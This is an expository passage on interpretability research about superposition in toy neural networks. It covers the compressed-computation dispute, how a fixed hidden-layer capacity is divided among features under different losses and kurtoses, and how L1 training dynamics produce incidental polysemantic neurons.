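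A residual connection, which adds a layer's input directly to its output, supplied the x, so the neurons seemed to have only the 100 ReLUs left to compute. Each feature was represented by its own fixed, random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space rather than fed directly to the neurons, and the outputs were read along the same directions.

The obvious solution without sharing gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network did better and treated all features about equally. When a single feature was active at 1, the output was about 1.6 instead of 2.

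Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reused the network in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* and said it appeared to use several neurons "polysemantically" for each function.

#### The hidden second task

The challenge came from Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which they first presented at a workshop in 2025. They showed that the random directions had changed the task. Write E for the table of directions, with one column of length 1 per feature. The residual connection delivers EᵀEx to the output instead of x. With 1,000 dimensions the columns are nearly at right angles, but not exactly, so EᵀE = I − M, where I is the identity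 matrix and M is a table of small numbers with zeros on its diagonal. The direct path therefore supplies x − Mx, and to reach x + ReLU(x) the neurons have to supply

ReLU(x) + Mx.

The second term adds a small amount of every other feature to each output. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have inner products of about 0.03, so each entry of M is small, but M has 9,900 off-diagonal entries. The network could have been lowering its loss by fitting part of this linear mixture instead of computing more than 50 ReLUs.

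Bhagat and colleagues tested this by training an ordinary one-layer network directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, which let them choose M. They reproduced the earlier results with the original kind of M, and a random M gave similar results. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the 50-feature solution on sparse inputs. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without mixing, its loss immediately rose to that solution's level, so the mixing had done more than help training find a good solution.

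In a sweep of random matrices whose entries had standard deviations from 0 to 0.08, the loss fell as the standard deviation rose to about 0.03, then increased. The neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 directions in which M was most positive. Weights that the researchers derived from M alone beat the 50-feature solution over part of the range, but didn't match the trained network. Shi and colleagues note that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars. Still, they tested the effect of M directly by removing it, and the advantage disappeared.

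#### Changing the exponent

This removed an example of computation in superposition but did not show that training never finds it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, kept the 100 features and 50 neurons, removed the residual connection and trained the network to output ReLU(x) alone. Each feature was active with probability 0.02, so two were active on average. With the usual squared error, the network learned 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

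They measured how evenly the error was spread by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. It was 0.999 with squared error. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and it varied by at most 0.003 across random seeds. Every exponent they tried above 2 led to sharing, so the fourth power isn't special.

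The resulting code was very regular. Each feature had large positive weights, averaging 0.34, to between 5 and 7 neurons and slightly negative weights to the rest. Each neuron had large weights from 10 to 12 features. When one positive feature was active alone, its 5 to 7 neurons responded and the ReLU set the others to zero. The output weights were close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them.

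To check that the set of active neurons identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the hidden values produced by one feature and placed them on the neurons of another. They did this for every pair of features with the same number of neurons, and the strongest output always switched to the second feature. They also replaced the trained weights with weights that used the same sets of neurons but had only three adjustable numbers. The resulting network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network.

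The solution that serves 50 features and ignores the rest had a loss 28 times that of the trained network. Adding a constant to the ignored outputs reduced this only to 26 times. The loss uses the fourth power of the error, so a ratio of 28 corresponds to errors about 2.3 times as large. The outputs of the shared code rose by only 0.81, rather than 1, for each unit of input, because weaker outputs also mean weaker false signals in the other features.

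The exponent matters because sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. With 5.5 neurons per feature and 11 features per neuron, one feature can overlap with up to about 54 others. Suppose an active feature causes false readings of 0.15 in 50 other outputs. The squares of these errors add up to about 1.1, slightly more than the squared error of 1 from ignoring a feature at full strength. Their fourth powers add up to only 0.025, while ignoring the feature still gives an error of 1, so sharing gives a much lower loss.

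How well a code works seems to depend a lot on how much the features overlap and very little on which features share which neurons. Codes that the researchers designed with five neurons per feature and as little overlap as possible came within 12% of the trained network's loss. Random codes whose overlap had not been minimized had losses up to 1.9 times as high. In a larger network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the errors were again evenly spread, although the researchers did not check the code itself.

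Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, found a similar code in a network with a different task, which was to output which few items of a large vocabulary were present. The network learned something close to a Bloom filter, a data structure that records each item by switching on several positions that other items also use. The two studies together are stronger evidence than either alone, particularly because Heimersheim was an author of all three papers in the compressed-computation dispute.

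The current answer to the dispute is that the original network probably did not compute more functions than it had neurons, but a modified version trained with a different loss probably does. It is unclear why Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network shared neurons under ordinary squared error. One likely reason is its output layer, whose biases and ReLU could remove negative and small positive false readings. The compressed-computation networks had neither, so every false reading added to the error. They also gave all 100 features equal importance, unlike Elhage and colleagues' network.

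The squared-error result is also a counterexample to the simplest form of the capacity view. The network had twice as many features as neurons, and each feature was active only 2% of the time, yet no two features shared a neuron. An exact ReLU(x) bends only where its feature x crosses zero, so computing this function for 50 features with 50 neurons requires a separate neuron for each feature. Scarce neurons and sparse features make sharing possible, but whether sharing lowers the loss also depends on how the loss weights many small errors relative to a few large ones, and on whether the output layer can remove the small errors.

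## The capacity view in mathematics

Whether features share dimensions depends on the loss as well as on scarcity and sparsity. A mathematical version of the capacity view therefore has to work out, for a given loss, which features get a dimension to themselves, which share and which the network leaves out. Scherlis and colleagues did this in 2022 by treating the m dimensions of the hidden layer as a fixed total capacity to divide among n features.

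### A feature's share of a dimension

Let wᵢ be the direction of feature i, which is column i of W. Its capacity is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including feature i itself. The numerator depends only on the length of the feature's own direction, and the denominator adds its overlaps with the others, so Cᵢ lies between 0 and 1. A feature with no direction at all has a capacity of 0 by convention. Elhage and colleagues had called the same quantity "feature dimensionality".

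If wᵢ is at right angles to every other direction, only the j = i term is left and Cᵢ = 1. The equally long, opposite directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have an inner product of −1, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Doubling the first direction to (2, 0) changes the capacities to 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

| Arrangement | Capacity of each feature | Total | Dimensions available |
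|---|---|---|---|
| One isolated feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite pair | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three directions 120 degrees apart | 2/3 | 2 | 2 |
| Regular pentagon | 2/5 | 2 | 2 |
| Overlapping pair (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96) | 0.78 | 1.55 | 2 |

The total equals the number of dimensions in every row except the last. The overlapping pair wastes almost half a dimension.

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the capacity Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between feature i and its linear readout, entry i of WᵀWx. For an opposite pair, Cᵢ is one half, the limit on linear readouts mentioned earlier. A ReLU readout can exceed this limit. Shi and colleagues warn that capacity describes the geometry of the weights and doesn't measure how accurately a network recovers a feature.

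The capacities can never add up to more than m. Scherlis and colleagues proved this in 2022, and Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a shorter proof. Let F = WWᵀ, and suppose for simplicity that F has an inverse. The denominator of Cᵢ is then wᵢᵀFwᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(wᵢ·wᵢ)² ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ),

so Cᵢ is at most wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ, a quantity that statisticians call the leverage score. The leverage scores of all the features add up to the trace of F⁻¹WWᵀ, which is the trace of the m × m identity matrix, or m. If F has no inverse, the same argument gives the rank of W, which is smaller than m.

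Scherlis and colleagues also proved a converse, that for any list of n numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to m, some W has exactly those capacities. The layer can therefore divide its dimensions among the features in any proportions, as long as no feature gets more than one dimension.

### Equal marginal benefit

The marginal benefit of capacity for a feature is the rate at which the loss falls as that feature's capacity grows, −∂L/∂Cᵢ. Suppose two features each have a capacity strictly between 0 and 1, and the first has the higher marginal benefit. Moving a little capacity from the second to the first then lowers the loss, so the allocation wasn't optimal. At the optimum, all features with partial capacity must have the same marginal benefit.

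A feature's marginal benefit can differ from the common level only when its capacity is zero or one. It can be higher at one, because the feature has no use for more than a full dimension, and lower at zero, because there is no capacity left to take away. The argument assumes that extra capacity never raises the loss and that every allocation within the budget is possible. It doesn't depend on the exact formula for capacity.

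Whether features share a dimension depends on how the marginal benefit changes as a feature gets more capacity. Suppose two equally important features have one dimension to divide between them. With diminishing returns, the first half of a dimension might lower a feature's loss by 0.7 and the second half by 0.3. Splitting the dimension then lowers the total loss by 1.4, while giving all of it to one feature lowers it by 1. With increasing returns, the first half might lower a feature's loss by 0.3 and the second half by 0.7, so splitting lowers the total loss by only 0.6, while giving all of it to one feature still lowers it by 1.

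The marginal benefits are equal at the even split in both cases. But with increasing returns, the even split is the worst division, so any small shift away from it lowers the loss. The same is true of any two features with partial capacity, so the shifting can stop only when every feature has a capacity of 0 or 1.

This reasoning is simplest when the benefit to one feature doesn't depend on how the other features divide the remaining capacity. This condition doesn't hold for neural networks in general, and Scherlis and colleagues were surprised to find a model in which it holds exactly.

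### A network that squares its inputs

In that model the network has to compute a single number,

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²,

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each of the m neurons squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output adds up the squares and a constant b. The loss is the squared difference between the output and y. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so their kurtosis κ is simply the average of xᵢ⁴. With one neuron per feature the network can compute y exactly, and with fewer it can't.

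The smallest interesting case has two features of importance 1 and a single neuron. If both weights are √a, the neuron's output is

a·x₁² + a·x₂² + 2a·x₁x₂.

The target has no x₁x₂ term, so the last term is pure interference, and it is zero unless both features are active. The other source of error is that a may differ from 1. The variance of each xᵢ² is κ − 1, the variance of x₁x₂ is 1, and the three quantities are uncorrelated. Once b has removed the average error, the expected loss is

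2(κ − 1)(1 − a)² + 4a².

This loss is smallest at a = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where it equals 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). If the neuron is used only for feature 1, the network gets feature 1 exactly right and has a loss of κ − 1 from ignoring feature 2. Sharing is therefore better when 4/(κ + 1) is less than 1, that is, when κ > 3. At κ = 9, the shared neuron has a loss of 3.2 and the dedicated neuron a loss of 8.

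A feature with high kurtosis is usually close to zero and occasionally large. Its square therefore varies a lot, which makes the loss high if the model ignores the feature, but the variance of the interference term stays at 1 when features are independent.

#### The general solution

For any number of features and neurons, the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The second sum counts every overlap between different features. By the definition of capacity, the overlaps of feature i add up to |wᵢ|⁴(1/Cᵢ − 1). The whole loss then splits into one term per feature, and each term depends only on that feature's length and capacity. After choosing the best length for each capacity, we get a marginal benefit of

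2 [(κ − 1)vᵢ / (2 + (κ − 3)Cᵢ)]².

Here Cᵢ appears only in the product (κ − 3)Cᵢ, so the sign of κ − 3 determines how the marginal benefit changes with capacity. If κ is above 3, the denominator grows with capacity and returns diminish. If κ is below 3, the denominator shrinks and returns increase, so the m most important features get one dimension each and the rest get none. If κ is exactly 3, the marginal benefit is constant at 2vᵢ². More important features still get a full dimension before less important ones get any capacity, but equally important features can divide a dimension in any way without changing the loss.

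For κ above 3, the optimal capacity is

Cᵢ = (κ − 1)/(κ − 3) · vᵢ/t − 2/(κ − 3),

with 0 in place of any negative result and 1 in place of anything larger than 1. The number t is the same for all features and takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to m. A feature gets a full dimension if its importance is at least t, and none if its importance is at most 2t/(κ − 1).

#### Kurtosis is not quite sparsity

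If a feature is active with probability p, and its strength when active has mean zero and kurtosis κ′, then the feature's overall kurtosis is κ = κ′/p. Making a feature rarer therefore raises its kurtosis. A feature that is always active has kurtosis κ′, which depends on how its strength varies.

| Strength when active | κ | Sharing is optimal for similar features if |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 3/p | p is below 1 |
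| Uniform between −a and a | 1.8/p | p is below 0.6 |
| Always +a or −a | 1/p | p is below about 0.33 |

At p = 0.5, equally important features should share if their strengths are normal or uniform, but not if they only take the values +a and −a. Describing the features as "sparse" doesn't distinguish these cases. The threshold also applies only to this task. Many of the toy models used features between 0 and 1, which do not have mean zero, and a loss that compares whole lists of outputs. We therefore can't use κ to predict whether their features should share.

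### Six features and three neurons

Scherlis and colleagues illustrated the solution with n = 6 features and m = 3 neurons. Five features have importance 1 and the sixth has importance V. Suppose each feature is active a third of the time and normally distributed when active, so that κ = 9. While all six have partial capacity, the sum of the capacities is 3 when t = 4(5 + V)/15, and the sixth feature's capacity is

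C₆ = (15V/(5 + V) − 1)/3.

| Importance V of the sixth feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 |

The sixth feature starts to get capacity when V passes 5/14 (about 0.36) and has a full dimension once V reaches 20/11 (about 1.82). Beyond that point, the other five features share the remaining two dimensions equally. At V = 1, the optimal network has an expected loss of 9.6, compared with 24 for a network that gives three features a neuron each and ignores the other three.

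Both limits depend on κ. In this example, the lower limit is 10/(3κ + 1) and the upper limit is 5(κ − 1)/(2κ + 4).

| κ | Activity p of a normally distributed feature | Ignored if V is below | Full dimension if V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 2.27 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.48 |

At κ = 3 the limits coincide, and the sixth feature jumps from no capacity to a full dimension as V passes 1. As κ grows, the network drops fewer features for being unimportant, but the upper limit never passes 2.5. For very large κ, the formula for capacity approaches vᵢ/t, so capacity becomes proportional to importance. The sixth feature's proportional share of the three dimensions is 3V/(5 + V), which reaches 1 at V = 2.5. In this model, a feature more than two and a half times as important as the others has a dimension to itself, however rare they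 all are.

Scherlis and colleagues plotted these results as a phase diagram, a map of which outcome is optimal at each combination of sparsity and importance. At low kurtosis, a sharp border separates "ignored" from "full dimension", and from κ = 3 a wedge of partial capacity opens between them. Trained networks gave much the same map. Networks that replaced the square with ReLU or GeLU (a smoother relative of ReLU) in both the target and the neurons did too, which is useful support because the formula covers only squares.

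The fit is worse for the task that Elhage and colleagues studied, where the network must reproduce its whole input. Scherlis and colleagues mapped that model too, and found an abrupt change for dense features and sharing for sparse ones. But capacity didn't rise smoothly with importance. Over a large region it stayed close to 1/2, the value for an opposite pair. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could still share when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, although the quadratic model would have given it a full dimension at a much lower importance. The general pattern carries over between tasks, but specific numbers such as 1.82 and 2.5 do not.

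### Rotation leaves capacity unchanged

Capacity depends on W only through inner products, which don't change when the hidden layer is rotated. A feature with a capacity of 1 has a dimension to itself, but that dimension may be a combination of several neurons. The theory therefore predicts which features share dimensions, but not whether any feature lines up with a neuron. Scherlis and colleagues mention rotated features as a separate cause of polysemantic neurons and set them aside.

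The quadratic model can't settle the matter either, even though its activation function acts on each neuron separately. The sum of the squared neuron inputs is the squared length of Wx, which a rotation preserves. For example, the two rotated neurons from the earlier table compute

(0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂)² + (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)² = x₁² + x₂².

Both features have a capacity of 1 and the output is exactly right, even though both neurons respond to both features. Scherlis and colleagues say their model represents the most important features monosemantically, but this is strictly true of dimensions, not neurons.

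Capacity doesn't fix how many features a neuron carries even without a rotation. Take the case V = 1, where all six features have a capacity of 1/2. One optimal network puts an opposite pair on each neuron, so every neuron carries two features. Another uses the six lines through opposite corners of a regular icosahedron, which have directions proportional to

(0, 1, 1.62), (0, −1, 1.62), (1, 1.62, 0), (−1, 1.62, 0), (1.62, 0, 1), (1.62, 0, −1).

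Each direction overlaps equally with the other five, and the squares of those five overlaps add up to the square of the single overlap in an opposite pair. Both arrangements therefore have the same capacities, lengths and loss of 9.6, but here every neuron carries four features, and no rotation turns one arrangement into the other.

How features are grouped affects how easily individual neurons can be interpreted. If the features form small groups at right angles to one another, some choice of axes gives neurons that each mix only a few features, but if they form one large interlocking group, neurons mix many features whatever the axes. Scherlis and colleagues found one large group in their quadratic networks, while Elhage and colleagues often found several small ones in theirs, such as pairs and pentagons.

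Something else has to tie the dimensions to neurons, and a ReLU on the hidden layer can do it. In *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Chan argues that sparsity weakens this effect too. If misalignment causes errors only when two features are active together, those errors become so rare that a training penalty or the randomness of the training steps can outweigh them. This is only partly right for a hidden ReLU that shares its weights with the readout, where a rotated feature can cause errors even when active alone, as in the 45-degree example, and those errors become rarer only in proportion to p.

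A further limit is that the allocation formula describes the network with the lowest loss, and training may end somewhere else.

### Theory from 2026

Later work has mostly returned to the model of Elhage and colleagues, which has a linear hidden layer and a ReLU on the output. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 such networks with 1,024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The capacities always added up to approximately m, the number of hidden dimensions, with slightly more left unused at high sparsity. This supports the view that training uses nearly all of a fixed total capacity, at least in toy models.

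They also proved that when a network uses all its available capacity, the features fall into groups, with features in different groups at right angles. Within a group, the directions form a tight frame, meaning that they cover all the dimensions of their subspace evenly. Each feature's capacity is proportional to its squared length within its group. Opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons are examples of such groups. Scherlis and colleagues had proved essentially the same structure in 2022, so the main additions in this work are the large sweep and a way to identify the shapes from the eigenvalues of the weights. The method deliberately ignores the choice of axes, so it can't show which neurons the features use.

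A feature can have a small capacity either because the network has dropped it or because it shares dimensions with many others, and one has to check the length of its direction to know which. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a network that compressed 160 features into 20 dimensions at a sparsity of 0.99. Each feature had a capacity of about 0.08, below the paper's preset threshold of 0.1 for a dropped feature, but the network still reconstructed its input with a low loss. The capacities add up to only about 13 of the 20 dimensions, so very sparse features don't always use all the available capacity. When the same sweep gave the network as many dimensions as features, every feature got its own dimension at all seven sparsity levels tested.

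#### When identical features get unequal treatment

In the quadratic model with κ above 3, equally important features with the same statistics all get a capacity of m/n, however narrow the layer is. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found that the model with an output ReLU behaves differently. They trained networks with 10,000 identical features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with directions of nearly equal length and one with directions of length close to zero. Networks with wider layers represented more features, and at a critical width they represented all 10,000.

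Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions, so they shared dimensions among some features while leaving out others that were no less important. The allocation rule can account for this if returns increase at first and diminish later. A tiny share of a dimension may be almost useless because of interference, so a narrow network does better to give larger shares to some features than tiny shares to all.

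Guo and colleagues estimated the critical width by comparing two costs. Leaving a feature out costs about the same at any width, in proportion to how often it is active. Representing it causes interference, which grows with the number of other active features and shrinks as the layer gets wider. If E is the average number of active features, the costs are similar when m is around

E log(n/E),

times a constant that depends on how the features' strengths vary. With n = 10,000 and E = 50, the expression comes to about 265. Above the critical width, the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/m. Below it, the loss comes mainly from the features left out and falls slowly. The estimate treats interference as normally distributed noise, but it matched the trained networks well.

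The same paper compares p with p² to show that a network with more independent, sparse features than dimensions should always make some features share a dimension. If m features each have their own dimension, the network can always lower its loss by pointing one more feature opposite an existing one. For equally important features with strengths uniform between 0 and 2, as in these experiments, an exact calculation shows that adding the feature lowers the loss whenever p is below 4/7.

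Guo and colleagues also varied how often different features were active. More frequent features got larger shares of the hidden dimensions, as measured by leverage score, and had less interference. When the layer was too narrow for all the features, the network tended to leave out the rarest. A feature's frequency relative to the others therefore works somewhat like importance in the quadratic model, whereas making every feature rarer encourages them to share dimensions.

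#### Reading the features back

The capacities alone do not determine whether a network can identify which features are active. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, studied this for features that are either 0 or 1, using the readout ReLU(WᵀWx + b). If the directions are close to a tight frame and no two overlap much, the readout identifies exactly the active features with high probability, provided the average number of active features is at most of order m/log n. This bound agrees closely with the critical width of Guo and colleagues, although their result concerns which directions have the lowest loss, rather than whether a given set of directions is readable.

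The guarantee is for random combinations of features. For it to hold for every possible combination, the number of active features must drop to the order of √m, even for the most evenly spread directions. With m = 10,000 dimensions and n = 1 million features, √m is 100, while m/log n is about 700. Much of the benefit of sharing therefore depends on the features being independent, so that the worst combinations seldom occur.

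## The accident view

The allocation theory describes the network with the lowest loss, so it doesn't determine whether features will share neurons when arrangements with and without sharing have exactly the same loss. Lecomte and colleagues, in *Incidental polysemanticity*, built a model in which this happens, and found that training often puts two features on one neuron while other neurons remain unused.

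### A task in which sharing costs nothing

The network is the main model of Elhage and colleagues without its biases, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx), with m at least as large as n. Lecomte and colleagues transpose W, writing the output as ReLU(WWᵀx), but the calculation is the same. The training data are just n inputs, each with one feature set to 1 and the others to 0. When feature i is active, the hidden vector is its direction wᵢ, and output j is ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ).

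Every output is correct if each direction has length 1 and no two directions have a positive inner product. Directions at right angles meet these conditions, and so does the opposite pair from the earlier table, in which two features share a neuron with opposite signs. A third feature can't share that neuron, because it would have the same sign as one of the two.

The hidden layer is linear, so its axes are special only because of an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the absolute hidden values to the loss. For a direction of length 1 along a single axis, this sum is 1. If the same direction spreads evenly over four neurons, each weight is 0.5 and the sum is 2. The full loss is

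L = Σᵢ [ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |wᵢₖ| ],

where wᵢₖ is the weight between feature i and neuron k.

In a reply to a reader, Lecomte wrote that the penalty was strong enough to align the features completely with the neurons. The best solutions must be aligned, because the sum of a vector's absolute entries is never smaller than its length, and the two are equal only if the vector lies along an axis. For small λ, the loss is lowest exactly when each feature has a length just under 1 and uses only one neuron, and no two features use the same neuron with the same sign.

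Separate neurons and shared neurons both satisfy this with identical losses, so the loss does not favor separation even when there are enough neurons for it. The network could also reach the lowest loss with n/2 neurons by putting two features on each. This result assumes that the features are never active together and that hidden values can be negative, and critics have questioned both assumptions.

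Each neuron has a positive and a negative slot, so two neurons have four slots. There are 12 ways to put two features in different slots, and these are all the best solutions. In four of them, both features share one neuron and the other neuron is idle. If training chose among the 12 solutions at random, this would happen in a third of the networks.

Some of the other simplifications matter less. The model uses the same weights to write a feature into the hidden layer and to read it out. Lecomte and colleagues argue that separate weights would end up almost the same if they start small or if training shrinks weights over time, because each set strengthens the other. The model also treats each feature as a single input coordinate, but any set of input directions at right angles gives the same dynamics after a fixed change of coordinates.

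### Three forces

Training moves each direction down the slope of the loss. Written as a continuous process in time t, this is

dwᵢ/dt = (1 − |wᵢ|²)wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ).

The exact slope has a factor of 4 in front of the first two terms. Leaving it out only rescales λ and the unit of time.

Lecomte and colleagues call the first term feature benefit. It lengthens wᵢ until its length is 1, multiplying all the entries by the same factor, so it doesn't favour any neuron. The second term, interference, pushes wᵢ away from any direction less than 90 degrees from it. The third term, regularization, comes from the L1 penalty and moves every nonzero weight towards zero at the same speed λ, regardless of size.

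Feature benefit is proportional to a weight's size and regularization isn't. That difference is enough to concentrate a feature on one neuron.

### Why one neuron wins

Take a single feature and ignore interference for now. The size of its weight on neuron k then changes at the rate

d|wᵢₖ|/dt = (1 − |wᵢ|²)|wᵢₖ| − λ = (1 − |wᵢ|²)(|wᵢₖ| − θ), where θ = λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²).

Weights larger than the threshold θ grow, and weights smaller than θ shrink. For example, if λ is 0.01 and the squared length is 0.9, then θ is 0.1. A weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02, while a weight of 0.05 changes at a rate of 0.005 − 0.01 = −0.005 and soon reaches zero. It then stays there, because feature benefit is proportional to the weight and so is also zero.

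Now take two nonzero weights of sizes a and b, with a larger than b. The λ terms cancel when we subtract one rate from the other, which leaves

d(a − b)/dt = (1 − |wᵢ|²)(a − b).

The gap between the two weights therefore keeps growing, so the weight that starts out largest stays largest until it is the only one left. Without interference, this argument is a proof, and it assumes nothing about the distribution of the starting weights except that there is no tie for the largest.

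The threshold has to rise during training, or several weights could survive above it. It rises because the feature's length soon settles where growth and regularization balance, which happens when (1 − |wᵢ|²)|wᵢ|² equals λ times the sum of the absolute weights. Substituting this into the formula for θ gives

θ = |wᵢ|² / Σₖ |wᵢₖ|.

The threshold is an average of the surviving weights in which larger weights count for more, so it always falls between the smallest and the largest. As the small weights disappear, the threshold rises above weights that used to exceed it. The process stops when one weight remains.

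### How long it takes

Suppose m′ weights are still nonzero. The squared length is close to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/√m′ and the sum of absolute weights is about √m′. From the balance above, 1 − |wᵢ|² is then about λ√m′, which is the rate at which the gaps grow. Eliminating half of the nonzero weights takes roughly 1/(λ√m′) time.

Each halving therefore takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. The last few take up most of the total time, which is of order 1/λ. Lecomte and colleagues proved this under reasonable assumptions about the starting weights, still without interference. The sum of absolute weights stays of order √m until time 1/(λ√m), then falls in proportion to 1/(λt), and is of order 1 from time 1/λ onwards. The proof does not give the constant factors.

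They also simulated one feature with m = 100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001. The code, vlecomte's *Numerical simulation of the sparsification of an encoding*, draws the starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.9/√m, or about 0.0028. It applies the rate equation without interference in time steps of 0.5, deletes each weight that reaches zero, and stops when only one remains.

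The feature's squared length starts at about 0.81, so the threshold starts at about 0.00005 and nearly all the weights grow. The squared length soon rises to about 0.9975, which is close to full length. The threshold is then about 0.004, and roughly four out of five weights are below it.

The code plots the simulated values against a prediction that sets all the unknown constants to 1. The predicted sum of absolute weights is 1/(1/√m + λt), and the predicted number of surviving weights is the square of that sum.

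| Time t | Predicted sum of absolute weights | Predicted surviving weights | Surviving weights from solving the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 76 | 5,800 | 14,600 |
| 10,000 | 9.7 | 94 | 240 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 |

The last column is calculated rather than simulated. The weights never change order, so the survivors at any time are the ones that started above some cut-off, which we can calculate for normally distributed weights. For most of the run, this gives about two and a half times as many survivors as the rough formula. The formula does give the correct speed of decline, and the proof establishes only that.

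A weight needs only a small initial lead to dominate a feature. The largest of 100,000 normally distributed weights is typically about 4.5 standard deviations from zero and accounts for about 0.02% of the feature's squared length. By time 1/λ, it accounts for nearly all of the squared length.

### What interference does early in training

With many features, all of them go through this process at the same time and interfere with one another. Lecomte and colleagues could not prove how the three forces interact. They argue informally that interference is weak at first and matters only later, when two features compete for the same neuron.

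Random directions of length about 1 in m dimensions have inner products of magnitude around 1/√m. About half of these inner products are positive, and only the positive ones interfere. Adding up their squares over all n features gives an interference of around n/(2m) along a feature's own direction. Feature benefit starts at a constant size that doesn't depend on m, so it is much larger than the interference when neurons greatly outnumber features.

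This part of the argument is less convincing when m = n, because interference is then about as large as feature benefit even at the start. Feature benefit also weakens as the feature approaches full length. In the simulation, 1 − |wᵢ|² drops from 0.19 to about 0.0025.

They have a better reason for thinking that early interference does little harm. When two directions have a positive inner product, each pushes the other away, and for a single pair the inner product shrinks at the rate |wᵢ|² + |wⱼ|². This rate is close to 2, so the inner product falls below a thousandth of its initial value within five units of time. With the simulation's settings, weights start disappearing in large numbers only after about 300 units. Most of the initial overlap should therefore be gone before the neurons start to drop out, at least when λ is small.

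Pushing the directions apart may still change which neuron has the largest weight for some features, but it affects the expected amount of sharing much less. All neurons are interchangeable at the start, so if the neuron with the largest weight for a feature changes, the new one is still equally likely to be any of the m neurons.

### Benign and malign collisions

As the weights become sparser, two features may come to share only one neuron. If that is neuron k, their inner product is wᵢₖwⱼₖ, and what happens next depends on the signs of the two weights.

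If the signs are opposite, the product is negative and the ReLU makes the interference zero. Neither feature affects the other, so both can keep growing on the same neuron. Lecomte and colleagues call this a benign collision, meaning that it does not increase the network's loss, but it does make the neuron hard to interpret.

If the signs are the same, the collision is malign, and interference pushes both weights towards zero, with strength wᵢₖwⱼₖ² on feature i and wⱼₖwᵢₖ² on feature j. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the push on the larger is 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096, or 16% of its size per unit of time, and the push on the smaller is 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144, or 36%. The smaller weight shrinks faster, which also weakens the push on the larger one. Usually the smaller weight soon reaches zero, and its feature has to settle on another neuron where it still has some weight. If the two weights are close in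 size, both may reach zero.

A feature that loses out in such a collision ends up on a neuron other than its best initial match. Lecomte and colleagues therefore treat the largest starting weight as the most likely, but not certain, to win. They wanted to calculate how often it wins, but that requires knowing how much damage a malign collision does when one weight is much larger than the other.

### Counting the shared neurons

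For any two features, the chance that both have their largest weight on the same neuron is 1/m. The chance that those weights have opposite signs is 1/2. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of benign collisions is

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n(n − 1)/(4m) ≈ n²/(4m).

This counts pairs at the start of training, which could differ from the number of shared neurons at the end for two reasons. Three features can start with the same favourite neuron, which counts as three pairs but only one shared neuron. Also, a feature that loses a malign collision can move to a neuron that another feature already uses. These effects matter most when m is close to n. But we can get almost the same number using only the features' final positions.

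Suppose again that each neuron has a positive and a negative slot, and that the n features are placed at random in the 2m slots, at most one per slot. The expected number of neurons with both slots full is then n(n − 1)/(2(2m − 1)). For n = m = 256 this is 63.9, close to the 63.75 from counting starting pairs. The starting-pair formula can therefore hold even in a narrow layer, if features displaced by competition for a slot settle roughly at random.

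Lecomte and colleagues tested this prediction by training networks with n = 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, and they found the factor of 1/4 fairly accurate too. They report that every trained weight was either zero or close to 1 or −1, so they could identify mixed neurons without the judgment by eye that the absolute-value experiment required.

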